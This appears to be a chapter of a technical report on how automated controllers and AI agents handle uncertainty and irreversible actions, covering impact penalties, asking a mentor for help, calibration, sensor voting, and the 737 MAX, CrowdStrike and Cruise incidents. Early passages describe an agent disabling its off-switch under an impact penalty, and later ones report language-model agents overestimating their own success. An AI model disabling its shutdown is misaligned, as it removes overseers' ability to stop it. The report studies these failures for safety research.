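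Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*. It penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

penalty = sum over the other goals of |value after the action − value after doing nothing|

The other goals can be random, and in small grid worlds, five of them were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that a destructive action interferes with many goals at once, probably including whatever the designers really wanted.

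The penalty applies to gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as to losses. Otherwise the agent could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on would leave it better able to pursue every goal. But preventing the reactor explosion would also incur a large penalty, because it greatly increases what the controller can do later. The controller would therefore act only if the task reward outweighed the penalty.

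The version that learned without a model of its surroundings also failed the off-switch test, in which the switch would end the run after two steps. An agent that disabled the switch at the first step and one that did nothing were both still running a step later, so the comparison showed a difference of only 1 instead of about 250. A comparison over more steps can include the delayed effect if the agent has a good model of what will happen.

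The penalty's weight is hard to set. In Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent began to cause side effects when the weight was small, and it never finished its task when the weight was above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during operation, and gives a formal limit on how often violations occur.

Another objection, raised in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), is that these penalty methods preserve the agent's own ability to act. A reactor controller might keep every valve working while harming the plant's neighbours. The paper instead requires an action to be acceptable for the people it affects before the agent's own goal counts.

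### Learners that can ask for help

A system can't use a penalty to identify which untried actions are dangerous. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two unknown actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The system can't find out which is which without trying one, and it can't go back. No learning method can guarantee a good result here without further assumptions.

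Their solution is to let the system ask a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the current situation. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), proved that a mentor alone is not enough. In the worst case, a system either keeps asking at a high rate forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

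They then proved that a system can avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, while asking less and less often, under two main conditions:

- The mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is that a good learner would make only a limited number of mistakes when predicting the mentor's choices.
- Advice carries over to similar situations. The extra risk from using the mentor's advice for one situation in another is at most a constant times the distance between the two.

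In this method, an ordinary learning program proposes an action. The system then looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If the match is close enough, the system takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. The more decisions the system has to make, the closer the match must be.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the total extra risk of catastrophe approaches zero as the number of decisions grows, whereas most guarantees in learning theory cover only the average. An average error of 1% would be good for a program that recommends films, but a system that makes 10,000 decisions, each with an extra 1% chance of catastrophe, has almost no chance of avoiding one.

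The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor, in an unlimited range of situations and with no chance to start again. Earlier guarantees held only if the number of situations was limited, every mistake was recoverable, or the system knew in advance what was safe.

The method requires many questions, and the number grows quickly with the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. With constants left out, the limit for a million decisions is about 32,000 questions with one measurement and more than 530,000 with ten. Starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number considerably, but Plaut and colleagues leave that to future work and say that their method is not ready for practical use.

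Several assumptions are also hard to meet. The system must measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar, and it must observe everything relevant about its situation. It also inherits the mentor's errors, because the guarantee is only relative to the mentor.

For a system under time pressure, the most important assumption is that the mentor answers before the situation changes. The proofs limit how many questions the system can ask but assume that asking takes no time. A reactor controller that waits a minute for an answer faces the same danger from delay as one that waits for another reading. The guarantee therefore suits slow decisions in unfamiliar situations better than emergencies.

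### Who decides what counts as irreversible

A system that treats irreversible actions differently needs some way to recognise them. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes defining them in a contract, for software agents whose actions an insurer might cover. The contract lists the outside things that matter, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to other people and security permissions. An action needs cover if it changes the likely state of any of these, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change by itself within agreed limits on time and cost.

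Under this definition, an action may count as irreversible for the agent even if someone else could reverse it. For example, a company can ask for a payment back, but the recipient has to cooperate. The limits are also a choice, because a day's work to restore a database may be acceptable to the company that runs it but disastrous for a hospital that depends on it.

A system can also learn from experience which actions are reversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggested in 2021 that if one state always comes before another in the records, the system can infer that it can't return from the later state to the earlier one. People then don't have to label every action. But a restart that nobody has attempted would look impossible, and the records may contain no examples of the rarest disasters.

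According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for risky actions by language-model agents during testing. One method replaces the real tools with a language model that imitates them, so mistakes do no damage. Such tests can find some dangerous actions before release, but the agent still has to recognise them while it is running.

A list of irreversible actions can easily leave out inaction. A plant's owner might label "shut down" as irreversible and require strong evidence for it, but leave "keep running" unlabelled, even though it may destroy the vessel and harm the neighbours. The controller would then protect the owner from the permanent loss caused by a shutdown, but leave everyone exposed to the permanent loss caused by continuing to run. A better list would include what happens if the controller does nothing for a minute, and the delay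 hazard.

Labelling actions one at a time also misses cases where each step is reversible but the whole series is not. The costs of undoing the steps add up, time limits run out, and several steps may rely on the same spare part or backup. Suppose the plant treats a change as irreversible if restoring the old state costs more than one batch. Six adjustments that each cost 0.2 of a batch to undo would each count as reversible, but undoing all six would cost 1.2 batches.

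Repeated waiting can have the same effect, as it did with Protos, the medical program that looked only one step ahead. With a delay hazard of 10% a minute, the chance that a real runaway has not yet done its damage is 90% after one minute but only 48% after seven.

Relative reachability can measure this build-up if it gives less weight to states that take longer to reach. With the discount of 0.99 per step that Krakovna and colleagues used in some tests, a state one step away counts as 99% reachable and a state a hundred steps away as 37% reachable. But a system that compares the result of each action only with the state just before it measures only a small loss each time. If it blocks only actions whose penalty exceeds a limit, it may allow all hundred steps.

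A designer can add a second check that compares the present state with the last one a person approved and limits the total effort needed to return to it. This would catch the six adjustments at the plant. It would also count changes the system did not cause, such as normal wear or an operator's decision, so someone has to update the approved state regularly. If they do so automatically after every small change, the total resets to zero each time and the check no longer works.

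## Whether the system's confidence can be trusted

So far the reactor's controller has used its sensor's exact error rates, which meant that 9 in 100 of the alarms it gave a 9% probability of being real were real. In practice the error rates are estimates, and if the controller's probability is wrong, even a well-chosen threshold can lead to the wrong action.

### How to measure calibration

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. To measure it, engineers group past forecasts with similar stated probabilities and count how often the danger was real in each group. For example, if a controller made 10,000 forecasts after unusual readings, they would count how many readings in each group were later found to come from real runaways.

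| Stated probability of a runaway | Forecasts | Real runaways | Actual frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | 0 points |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 10% | 0 points |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 30 points |

The most common summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between forecast probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. Here it is only 0.3 percentage points because 99% of the forecasts have no gap, even though the gap is 30 points in the group where the controller is most likely to act.

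The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a real danger counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better, and this controller scores 0.020. A controller that gave every reading the same probability, the overall frequency of 2.4%, would score 0.023. It would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because a threshold also needs *discrimination*, meaning higher probabilities for real dangers than for false ones. Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen real danger gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. A result of 50% is no better than guessing.

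The gap can be even larger in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose 60 of the 100 confident forecasts came from ordinary operation, and 54 were right, or exactly 90%. The other 40 came after the plant switched to a new raw material, and only 6 were right, or 15%. If a shutdown loses one batch and the controller must choose at once, the error doesn't change the right choice, because 15% is still above the 5% threshold. If a shutdown ruins the reactor, the threshold is 32%, and the controller would be wrong to act in any of the 40 cases.

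Emergencies are too rare to check precisely whether a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a system has stated 90% confidence only ten times and has been right nine times, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 55% to more than 99%.

### Repeated readings from one sensor

The 91% probability of a runaway after two alarms in a row depended on the readings being independent. Suppose instead that half of the reactor's false alarms come from a lasting fault, such as a damaged cable, and always repeat on the next reading. Of the 9,990 false alarms in a million checks, 4,995 repeat because of the fault and about 50 more repeat by chance. Only 980 runaways produce two alarms, so the probability of a runaway after the second alarm is 980 / (980 + 5,045), or 16%. The second alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 2 instead of 99.

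A third reading would leave the probability at about 16%, whatever it showed. By then, nearly all the remaining false alarms come from the fault, and the faulty sensor gives an alarm about as reliably as a sensor does during a real runaway. A controller that still treated the readings as independent would calculate 99.9% after a third alarm. Repeated readings from one flawed source can therefore make a controller more confident without giving it new information.

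Dependence between readings also makes waiting less worthwhile. With independent readings, waiting for a second reading after one alarm was better as long as the delay hazard was below 52% a minute. With the lasting fault, the limit is about 26%, because the second reading filters out only half of the false alarms. After two alarms, a third reading doesn't help, so the controller should use the thresholds for a forced choice. It should shut down if a shutdown would lose one batch, and keep running if a shutdown would ruin the reactor.

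### Voting among sensors

Several sensors can provide more evidence without a minute's wait. Suppose each misses 1% of runaways and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal checks, and their errors are independent. The designer can choose how many must agree before the controller shuts the reactor down. The last column uses the earlier losses of 1 batch for a false alarm and 19 for a miss.

| Shut down on an alarm from | Misses | False alarms | Probability of a runaway after a shutdown signal | Loss per million checks (in batches) |
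|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | 9% | 10,180 |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 5% | 19,880 |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 91% | 480 |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 77% | 300 |

With two sensors, the designer can reduce either misses or false alarms, but only by nearly doubling the other. Three sensors reduce both, because one faulty sensor can't cause or prevent a shutdown on its own. For comparison, a single-sensor controller that waits a minute for a second alarm loses about 2,340 batches per million checks if the delay hazard is 10%, mostly because vessels burst during the wait.

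The sensors may still fail together, for example because they share a power supply or the same technician miscalibrated them. Suppose 5% of each sensor's errors affect all three at once. These shared errors occur in 0.05% of cases, and voting cannot remove them. The remaining, independent errors make a two-of-three vote wrong in only 0.027% of cases. The total is 0.077%, more than two and a half times the original figure, and most of it comes from shared errors.

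Adding sensors of the same kind soon stops helping. A three-of-five vote would have an error rate of 0.051%, and no number of sensors could bring it below 0.05%. If a normal reactor sets off every sensor in 0.05% of checks, unanimous alarms have a likelihood ratio of at most 2,000. At the reactor's base rate, the probability of a runaway is then at most 67%, even if a hundred sensors agree. Keeping three sensors but reducing shared errors from 5% of all errors to 1%, perhaps by combining temperature and pressure measurements, would lower the error rate to 0.04%.

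### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. A flight-control function called MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle, but it used only one of the two sensors at a time.

*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, describes how this led to the crash of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board. From the takeoff roll onward, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. Each time the pilots raised it with the electric trim, they also reset MCAS, which could act again five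 seconds later. Eventually, pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force was not enough to hold altitude.

A single comparison with the right sensor would have exposed the error, but further readings from the left sensor would not, because they all had much the same bias. The aircraft was designed to warn pilots with a message when the sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled the message on aircraft without an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen.

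Boeing relied on one sensor because it had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "hazardous". According to KNKT, a major failure may have a probability of up to 1 in 100,000, while a hazardous one must have a probability below 1 in 10 million, which generally requires two sensors. The investigators used the fleet's flying hours to estimate the sensors' failure rate at about 1 in a million, which is low enough for a major failure but ten times the limit for a hazardous one. This estimate is very rough because it is based on one failure.

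The lower category depended on the assumption, consistent with official guidance, that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. On the aircraft's previous flight, with the same fault, the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. They then switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Boeing had discussed repeated activations during development but judged them no worse than a single one, and it never simulated a false sensor signal that triggered MCAS. MCAS's reliance on a false signal was dangerous partly because the pilots expected to correct the error did not know the system existed. KNKT lists nine contributing factors, including poor maintenance records and the crew's difficulty managing the emergency.

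Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after MCAS again responded to a false signal. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators' final report, which gives repeated nose-down commands as the most probable cause and lists reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor. The NTSB concluded that the sensor had lost its vane, most likely when it hit a bird, and objected that the Ethiopian report omitted the evidence for this. If both findings are right, a calibration error and a bird strike led to the same failure because MCAS had no second source to check.

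Boeing's revised software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Requiring this agreement makes false activations much rarer, but it also makes MCAS unavailable whenever one sensor fails, because the software can detect that the sensors disagree but not which one is right. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a false activation is more dangerous than flying without MCAS. The revised MCAS also acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, which limits the harm if both sensors are wrong in the same way.

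### Agents that overestimate their success

A language-model agent can estimate the probability that its own work is correct, and a developer can let it proceed when the estimate passes a threshold. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested such estimates on 100 difficult programming tasks. An agent tried to solve each task, and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. Some made their estimates before the work began, and others after reviewing the finished solution, with either ordinary instructions or instructions to look for bugs.

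| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after an ordinary review | Estimate after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every estimate was far too high. A developer who accepted every solution rated at 70% or more would have accepted 72% of the failed solutions if the ratings came from an ordinary review, and 45% if they came from a search for bugs.

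The agents were also poor at telling success from failure. After an ordinary review, a successful solution had only a 51% to 58% chance of getting a higher confidence estimate than a failed one. Estimates made before the work used less information but did slightly better for all three models, though the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer and distracts it from the task's difficulty. In one example, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it doubted that anyone could find a required setting without outside documentation. After seeing a solution that looked sound, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

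Agents that watched the work in progress often became less confident, but their confidence fell by similar amounts whether the work later succeeded or failed. A developer who stopped a run whenever confidence dropped would therefore also stop many runs that would have succeeded.

Newer models have replaced these three, and 100 programming tasks are a small sample. However, other studies found overconfidence in different models and tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. All of them overestimated their success, although most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

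*Blind Spots* (2026) tested agents on command-line tasks, again asking them to estimate their chance of success before they began. The average estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. Overconfidence that grows with difficulty is the error that matters most for a threshold, because it makes an agent on a harder task more likely to proceed when it should not.

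### When repeated runs agree

A developer can run a model several times and see how often its answers match, instead of asking it how confident it is. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models, with 50 answers to each question in each test. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, that answer was wrong.

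This much agreement among the 50 answers raised the probability that GPT-4.1's majority answer was correct only from 48% to 52%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. For a smaller model told to reason step by step, the probability rose from 58% to 72%, a ratio of about 1.9. Agreement was weakly related to correctness in every test. It would have been overwhelming evidence if the answers had been independent, but they all come from the same model, so a misconception can recur in every run, much like the fault that repeats the reactor's false alarms. Ding also traced part of the agreement to a preference for options in certain positions.

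When an agent searches for information, repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a Llama model ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its internal states partway through. When the states were similar, the runs tended to take a similar number of steps. But the levels of similarity for questions the model reliably got right overlapped with those for questions on which it consistently gave a wrong answer, and they concluded that the measure "detects stability, not correctness". Much of the similarity came from runs that had found the same documents, so a misleading document could lead them all to the same mistake.

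Consistency is least reliable as a sign of correctness on hard tasks. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents that behaved consistently were more often correct across 8,000 runs overall, but on hard questions, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were scored as wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) found near-perfect agreement between repeated runs when models selected genes from experimental data, yet some of these selections shared no genes with the results of a standard statistical method.

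Answers from different models are more independent than answers from repeated runs of one model, but their errors can still overlap. In an exploratory test, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. In the programming tests by Kaddour and colleagues, three models predicted whether the work would succeed. When they predicted before the work began, all three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs in finished solutions, they agreed in only 44% of cases, but 38% of those shared predictions were right.

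Even a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones may not lead to better results. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, tested a system that reworded each prompt three times and replaced the first answer if fewer than half of the new answers matched it. With a small model, a correct result had a 99% chance of getting a higher score than a wrong one. Yet the system succeeded and failed on exactly the same tasks as a model that answered once, and it made more than four times as many model calls.

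Sethi explains this by counting what a replacement can repair and what it can damage. Let e be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, r the share of those that a new answer corrects, and k the share of right answers that it spoils. The gain from each replacement is:

gain = e × r − (1 − e) × k

If 60% of flagged answers are wrong, and replacing flagged answers corrects 20% of the wrong ones but spoils 10% of the right ones, accuracy on flagged answers rises by 8 percentage points (0.12 − 0.04). Replacing an answer is then worthwhile only if the resources it uses are worth less than 8% of the value of a correct answer. If the new answers never correct wrong ones, replacement improves nothing, however well the confidence score identifies mistakes. The score can still help an agent decide when not to act, because the agent can hold back a bad action without having a better one.

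Sethi's experiments do not rule out that replacement sometimes works. In a later test with a larger model, the system replaced none of its 60 answers to mathematics problems. In another comparison, the model made only four mistakes that a replacement could have corrected, too few for a statistically reliable improvement, which required at least six.

### What the remedies assume

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is *recalibration*, which uses past results to convert a system's stated probabilities into more accurate ones. If events forecast at 90% have occurred 60% of the time, the system treats a stated 90% as 60%. A common version, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve to past forecasts and outcomes. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, the expected calibration error fell to 1 percentage point, compared with 30 points for the search for bugs.

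Recalibration assumes that the relation between stated and actual probability will stay the same. In the invented forecasts at the start of this section, it would lower 90% to 60% for both raw materials. But 90% was right in ordinary operation, and 60% would still be 45 points too high for the new material. Recalibration also cannot improve discrimination. After recalibration, an agent that succeeds 35% of the time and can barely tell its good work from its bad would assign nearly all of it a probability of about 35%. Those estimates would be well calibrated, but a developer who requires 90% before the agent acts would almost never let it act.

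*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a probability. The method needs past cases with known answers and works in three steps:

1. Give each past case a score for how badly the system's prediction fitted the true answer.
2. Choose a cut-off from those scores. With 99 past cases and a target of 95%, it is the 95th-lowest score.
3. For a new case, keep every possible answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

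If the new case comes from the same source as the past ones, the score of its true answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The set therefore has at least a 95% chance of containing the true answer. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets become larger. For the reactor, the set might contain "runaway", "normal" or both, and the controller could seek more evidence when it contains both.

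The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the new case could have appeared anywhere among the old ones without changing the probabilities. A new raw material or a worn sensor breaks this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 99% of cases are familiar and the set contains the truth in 96% of those, the average is still about 95% even if the set is wrong in every unfamiliar case.

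Rare dangers create a similar difficulty. Because only 1 in 1,000 checks involves a runaway, a controller that always reported "normal" would be right 99.9% of the time and miss every runaway. Engineers can avoid this by using only past runaways to set a separate cut-off. But to guarantee that the set includes "runaway" in 99% of real runaways, without including it every time, they need at least 99 recorded ones. Few plants have that many. Engineers can use simulated runaways instead, but then the guarantee holds only if real runaways resemble the simulated ones.

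An *out-of-distribution alarm* is meant to detect when these assumptions fail. It measures how much a new input differs from the data engineers used to build and test the system. If the difference is too large, the controller stops relying on its usual probability. The alarm can work only if the important change appears in something it measures, and a learner that requests help only in unfamiliar situations has the same limitation. For example, a detector that received data from only one angle-of-attack sensor might classify a false reading as an ordinary steep climb, while one that compared both sensors would detect a 21-degree difference.

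If unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of these alarms may be false, as with single alarms from the reactor's sensor. An alarm can indicate that the controller's probability estimate may be unreliable, but it doesn't provide a better one, and the delay hazard continues while the controller looks for one.

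## Partial actions and safe states

When a controller's estimate is uncertain, it can often do something between shutting the reactor down and waiting. For example, it can add cooling, prepare the shutdown without starting it, or stop the reaction in a way that it can still reverse for a short time.

### Slowing the danger

Suppose that after one alarm the controller can run extra cooling for a minute while it takes a second reading. The cooling cuts the delay hazard to a fifth, but it spoils some of the product, a loss of 0.05 of a batch. The expected costs, in batches, are:

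| Delay hazard per minute | Shut down at once | Wait for a second reading | Add cooling and take a second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.91 | 1.38 | 0.35 |

With a hazard of 80%, the controller would otherwise have to shut down after one alarm. The cooling gives it time to check.

At a hazard of 10%, cooling is better than waiting without cooling once the probability of a runaway exceeds about 3%, because the loss from a false alarm is now so small. But a controller that cooled the batch at all 9,990 false alarms in a million checks would still lose about 500 batches.

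Cooling can also keep the sensor from detecting a runaway. If the lower temperature meant that the sensor detected only 80% of runaways instead of 99%, the loss at a hazard of 10% would rise from 0.11 to 0.43, more than twice the loss from waiting without cooling. A designer could avoid this by also measuring how much heat the cooling removes.

For a car, the equivalent is to brake lightly at the first sign of danger. Slowing from 43 to 30 miles per hour roughly halves the distance the car then needs to stop. But braking can endanger people behind the car. According to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), a copy of a US recall record, the driverless-taxi company Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems because they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

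A security program can cut one suspect computer off from a network. This interrupts one person's work instead of everyone's, but it contains an infection only if the infection has not already spread.

### Releasing an action in stages

An action that affects many machines can start with a few of them. This protects most of the machines if the action turns out to be harmful, but delays the benefit to them if it is useful.

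CrowdStrike, whose security software watches computers for attacks, released only some updates in stages. New versions of the program went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company released files describing new methods of attack without these stages, so that the software could respond to new threats quickly.

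According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one such file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The file crashed Windows computers, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that by then the file had made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair the others.

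CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch present since February. The definition of a new type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. In the tests and in the first four rules sent to customers, the 21st field accepted any value, so the program never read that input. One of the new rules in July required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of its list of inputs and crashed the operating system.

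An automatic validator had passed the new rule, because it was also built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 inputs. CrowdStrike relied on the validator, a stress test from March and the success of the earlier rules. None of this was evidence about the 21st input, since no earlier rule had used it. More checks based on the same definition would not have helped.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It also adopted staged release for these files, so each new rule now goes to a small trial group and then to successively larger ones, with monitoring after each step. CrowdStrike can withdraw a rule if problems appear, and customers can choose when and where to install updates. Unlike the validator, a trial group can expose a fault that nobody thought to look for.

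Pausing after a stage is worthwhile when:

q × g × D > W

Here q is the probability that the update is defective, g is the probability that the stage reveals the defect, D is the damage a defect would do to each remaining machine, and W is the average harm to each of those machines from not having the update during the pause. Suppose 1 in 1,000 updates is defective, a stage reveals 90% of defects, and a crashed computer costs $500 to repair. A pause is worthwhile if waiting for the update costs less than 45 cents per computer. The wait could easily cost more during a fast-spreading attack, so sending the update to everyone at once might be right.

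The July fault would probably have shown up quickly in a trial group, because it crashed a computer the next time Windows sent a common type of message. Detecting rarer faults requires larger groups. If a fault crashes 1 computer in 100, a group of 100 has a 63% chance of revealing it and a group of 500 has a 99% chance. Even a large group will miss a fault that appears only after the monitoring period ends.

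### Preparing an action or keeping it reversible

Some actions take time to start. Suppose the reactor's shutdown system needs a minute to build up pressure. If the controller starts building pressure only after a second alarm, a real runaway has two minutes to burst the vessel. If it starts after the first alarm and holds the shutdown ready, the runaway has only one. With a hazard of 10%, preparing early saves about 0.15 of a batch on average, so it is worthwhile if the preparation itself loses less than that.

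A prepared action may start by accident, and the evidence for it may go out of date while the system waits. The controller must therefore check current readings before it carries out the action, and cancel the preparation if no confirmation arrives. Preparing one response can also block another, for example if both need the same pump.

A system can also act at once and leave a fixed period in which someone can reverse the action. An antivirus program might quarantine a suspect file for 30 days instead of deleting it. This stops the danger and lets the owner recover the file if it is harmless. But the owner has to notice in time, and the designer has to decide what happens if nobody responds. If the program deletes the file on day 31, an owner who was away for a month loses it.

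The period for reversing an action must also be long enough to finish the check. Suppose restarting the reactor within a minute of a shutdown loses a tenth of a batch, and restarting it later loses the whole batch. A conclusive check takes about a minute, and there is a 10% chance that the hazard is real. Waiting for the check before acting loses an average of 0.17 of a batch. Shutting down first loses an average of 0.09 if the check always finishes in time, but 0.50 if it finishes too late half the time. Waiting is better if more than about one check in ten finishes too late.

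### Moving towards an option before choosing it

A robot may have to travel before it can carry out a choice, and it can start moving before it has decided. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) models a decision-maker on a line with a reward at each end. The decision-maker knows the value of one reward and has to estimate the other from noisy observations at set times. It must reach an end to claim the reward there. It loses a fixed amount per unit of time, and the effort of moving, which increases with speed, also counts as a loss.

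The researchers calculated the best policy by working backward from the last observation. A decision-maker that expected a second observation often claimed its reward later than one that received only the first. This delay was most common when the difference between the two rewards was small relative to the noise and the penalty for waiting was small.

In one example, a decision-maker chose between a known reward worth 1 and an uncertain reward, and received three observations. If its estimate of the uncertain reward rose to 1.90 after the second observation, it claimed that reward before the third. If the estimate was 0.85, it moved towards the known reward but could still choose either. If the estimate was 1.10, it stayed uncommitted, even though it had time to reach the uncertain reward before the third observation.

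Under some conditions, Wang and colleagues could also limit how many observations are worth considering. After j observations, one more can improve the expected reward by at most:

σ / √(2π × j × (j + 1))

Here σ is the typical size of the noise. This maximum shrinks as observations accumulate, while the waiting cost per observation stays the same. The decision-maker can ignore all later observations once the maximum is no larger than the waiting cost for one observation minus the highest possible travel cost to the preferred reward. With σ = 0.5, a waiting cost of 0.05 and a travel cost of at most 0.025, this happens after the eighth observation. The best policy may stop sooner. The limit does not apply if the waiting cost for one observation is lower than the highest possible travel cost.

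In another version, observations of the uncertain reward became more accurate as the decision-maker approached it. The first observation suggested that this reward was worth slightly less than the known one. The best policy was still to move towards the uncertain reward, because a more accurate observation might change the choice. When accuracy was the same everywhere, the best policy was to drift towards the known reward instead. Moving towards the option that looks worse is worthwhile when the options are close in value, the next observation will be much more accurate from nearby, and turning back takes little time or effort.

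The model applies only loosely to emergencies. In the model, the penalty for waiting is the same at every moment and neither reward disappears, but in an emergency the danger of delay can rise until the chance to act is gone. Approaching an option is also harmless in the model, but a robot that moves closer to a suspected gas leak for a better reading may ignite the gas. Wang and colleagues mention aircraft collision warnings as a real case in which delay can be best when another aircraft's path is uncertain, because it may become clearer whether the pilots should climb or descend.

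### When stopping is safe

Many systems have a *safe state*, a condition that their designers assume is low-risk and that they enter when they cannot decide what to do. The assumption is usually reasonable for industrial trips, which shut machinery down automatically. A metal press that stops when a hand breaks a light beam loses a few seconds of production if the signal was false, so its designers can let weak evidence stop it.

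Even in a factory, a safe stop depends on which parts are shut down. A reactor controller that switched off the cooling pump along with the heater could cause the runaway reaction it was meant to prevent.

Other systems have no safe way to stop. An aircraft cannot pause in mid-air, and a ventilator that switches itself off when its sensors disagree may suffocate the patient. These systems need a simpler way to keep working. A ventilator, for example, could switch to a fixed breathing rate and sound an alarm to call a nurse. Boeing's revised MCAS can safely switch itself off when its two sensors disagree only because the pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

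Cars fall between these cases. Stopping is usually safe in a car park but dangerous in a fast motorway lane or on a railway crossing. Developers of driverless cars call the safe state a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the one with the least risk.

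To choose a safe state, a system has to judge its surroundings as well as its own faults. Cruise (2024) published a ranking of five degraded states as part of an investigation of one of its cars:

| State | What the car can still do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Work normally until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
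| 4 | Slow gradually to a stop while steering away from high-risk areas |
| 5 | Stop quickly in its lane |

The ranking lets the response match the severity of the fault, so that a minor fault does not leave a car blocking traffic. But it describes only what the car can still do, and even a fully working car can stop in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, an empty, driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to reach a safer place. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes.

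The woman was crossing against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The Cruise car had correctly tracked both her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the software checked only whether either of them would cross the car's path, not whether they might hit each other.

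The impact threw the woman into the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. The car braked and steered because the software detected something in the road ahead. It still hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, only half a mile per hour below the top speed it had reached, and its left front wheel ran over her.

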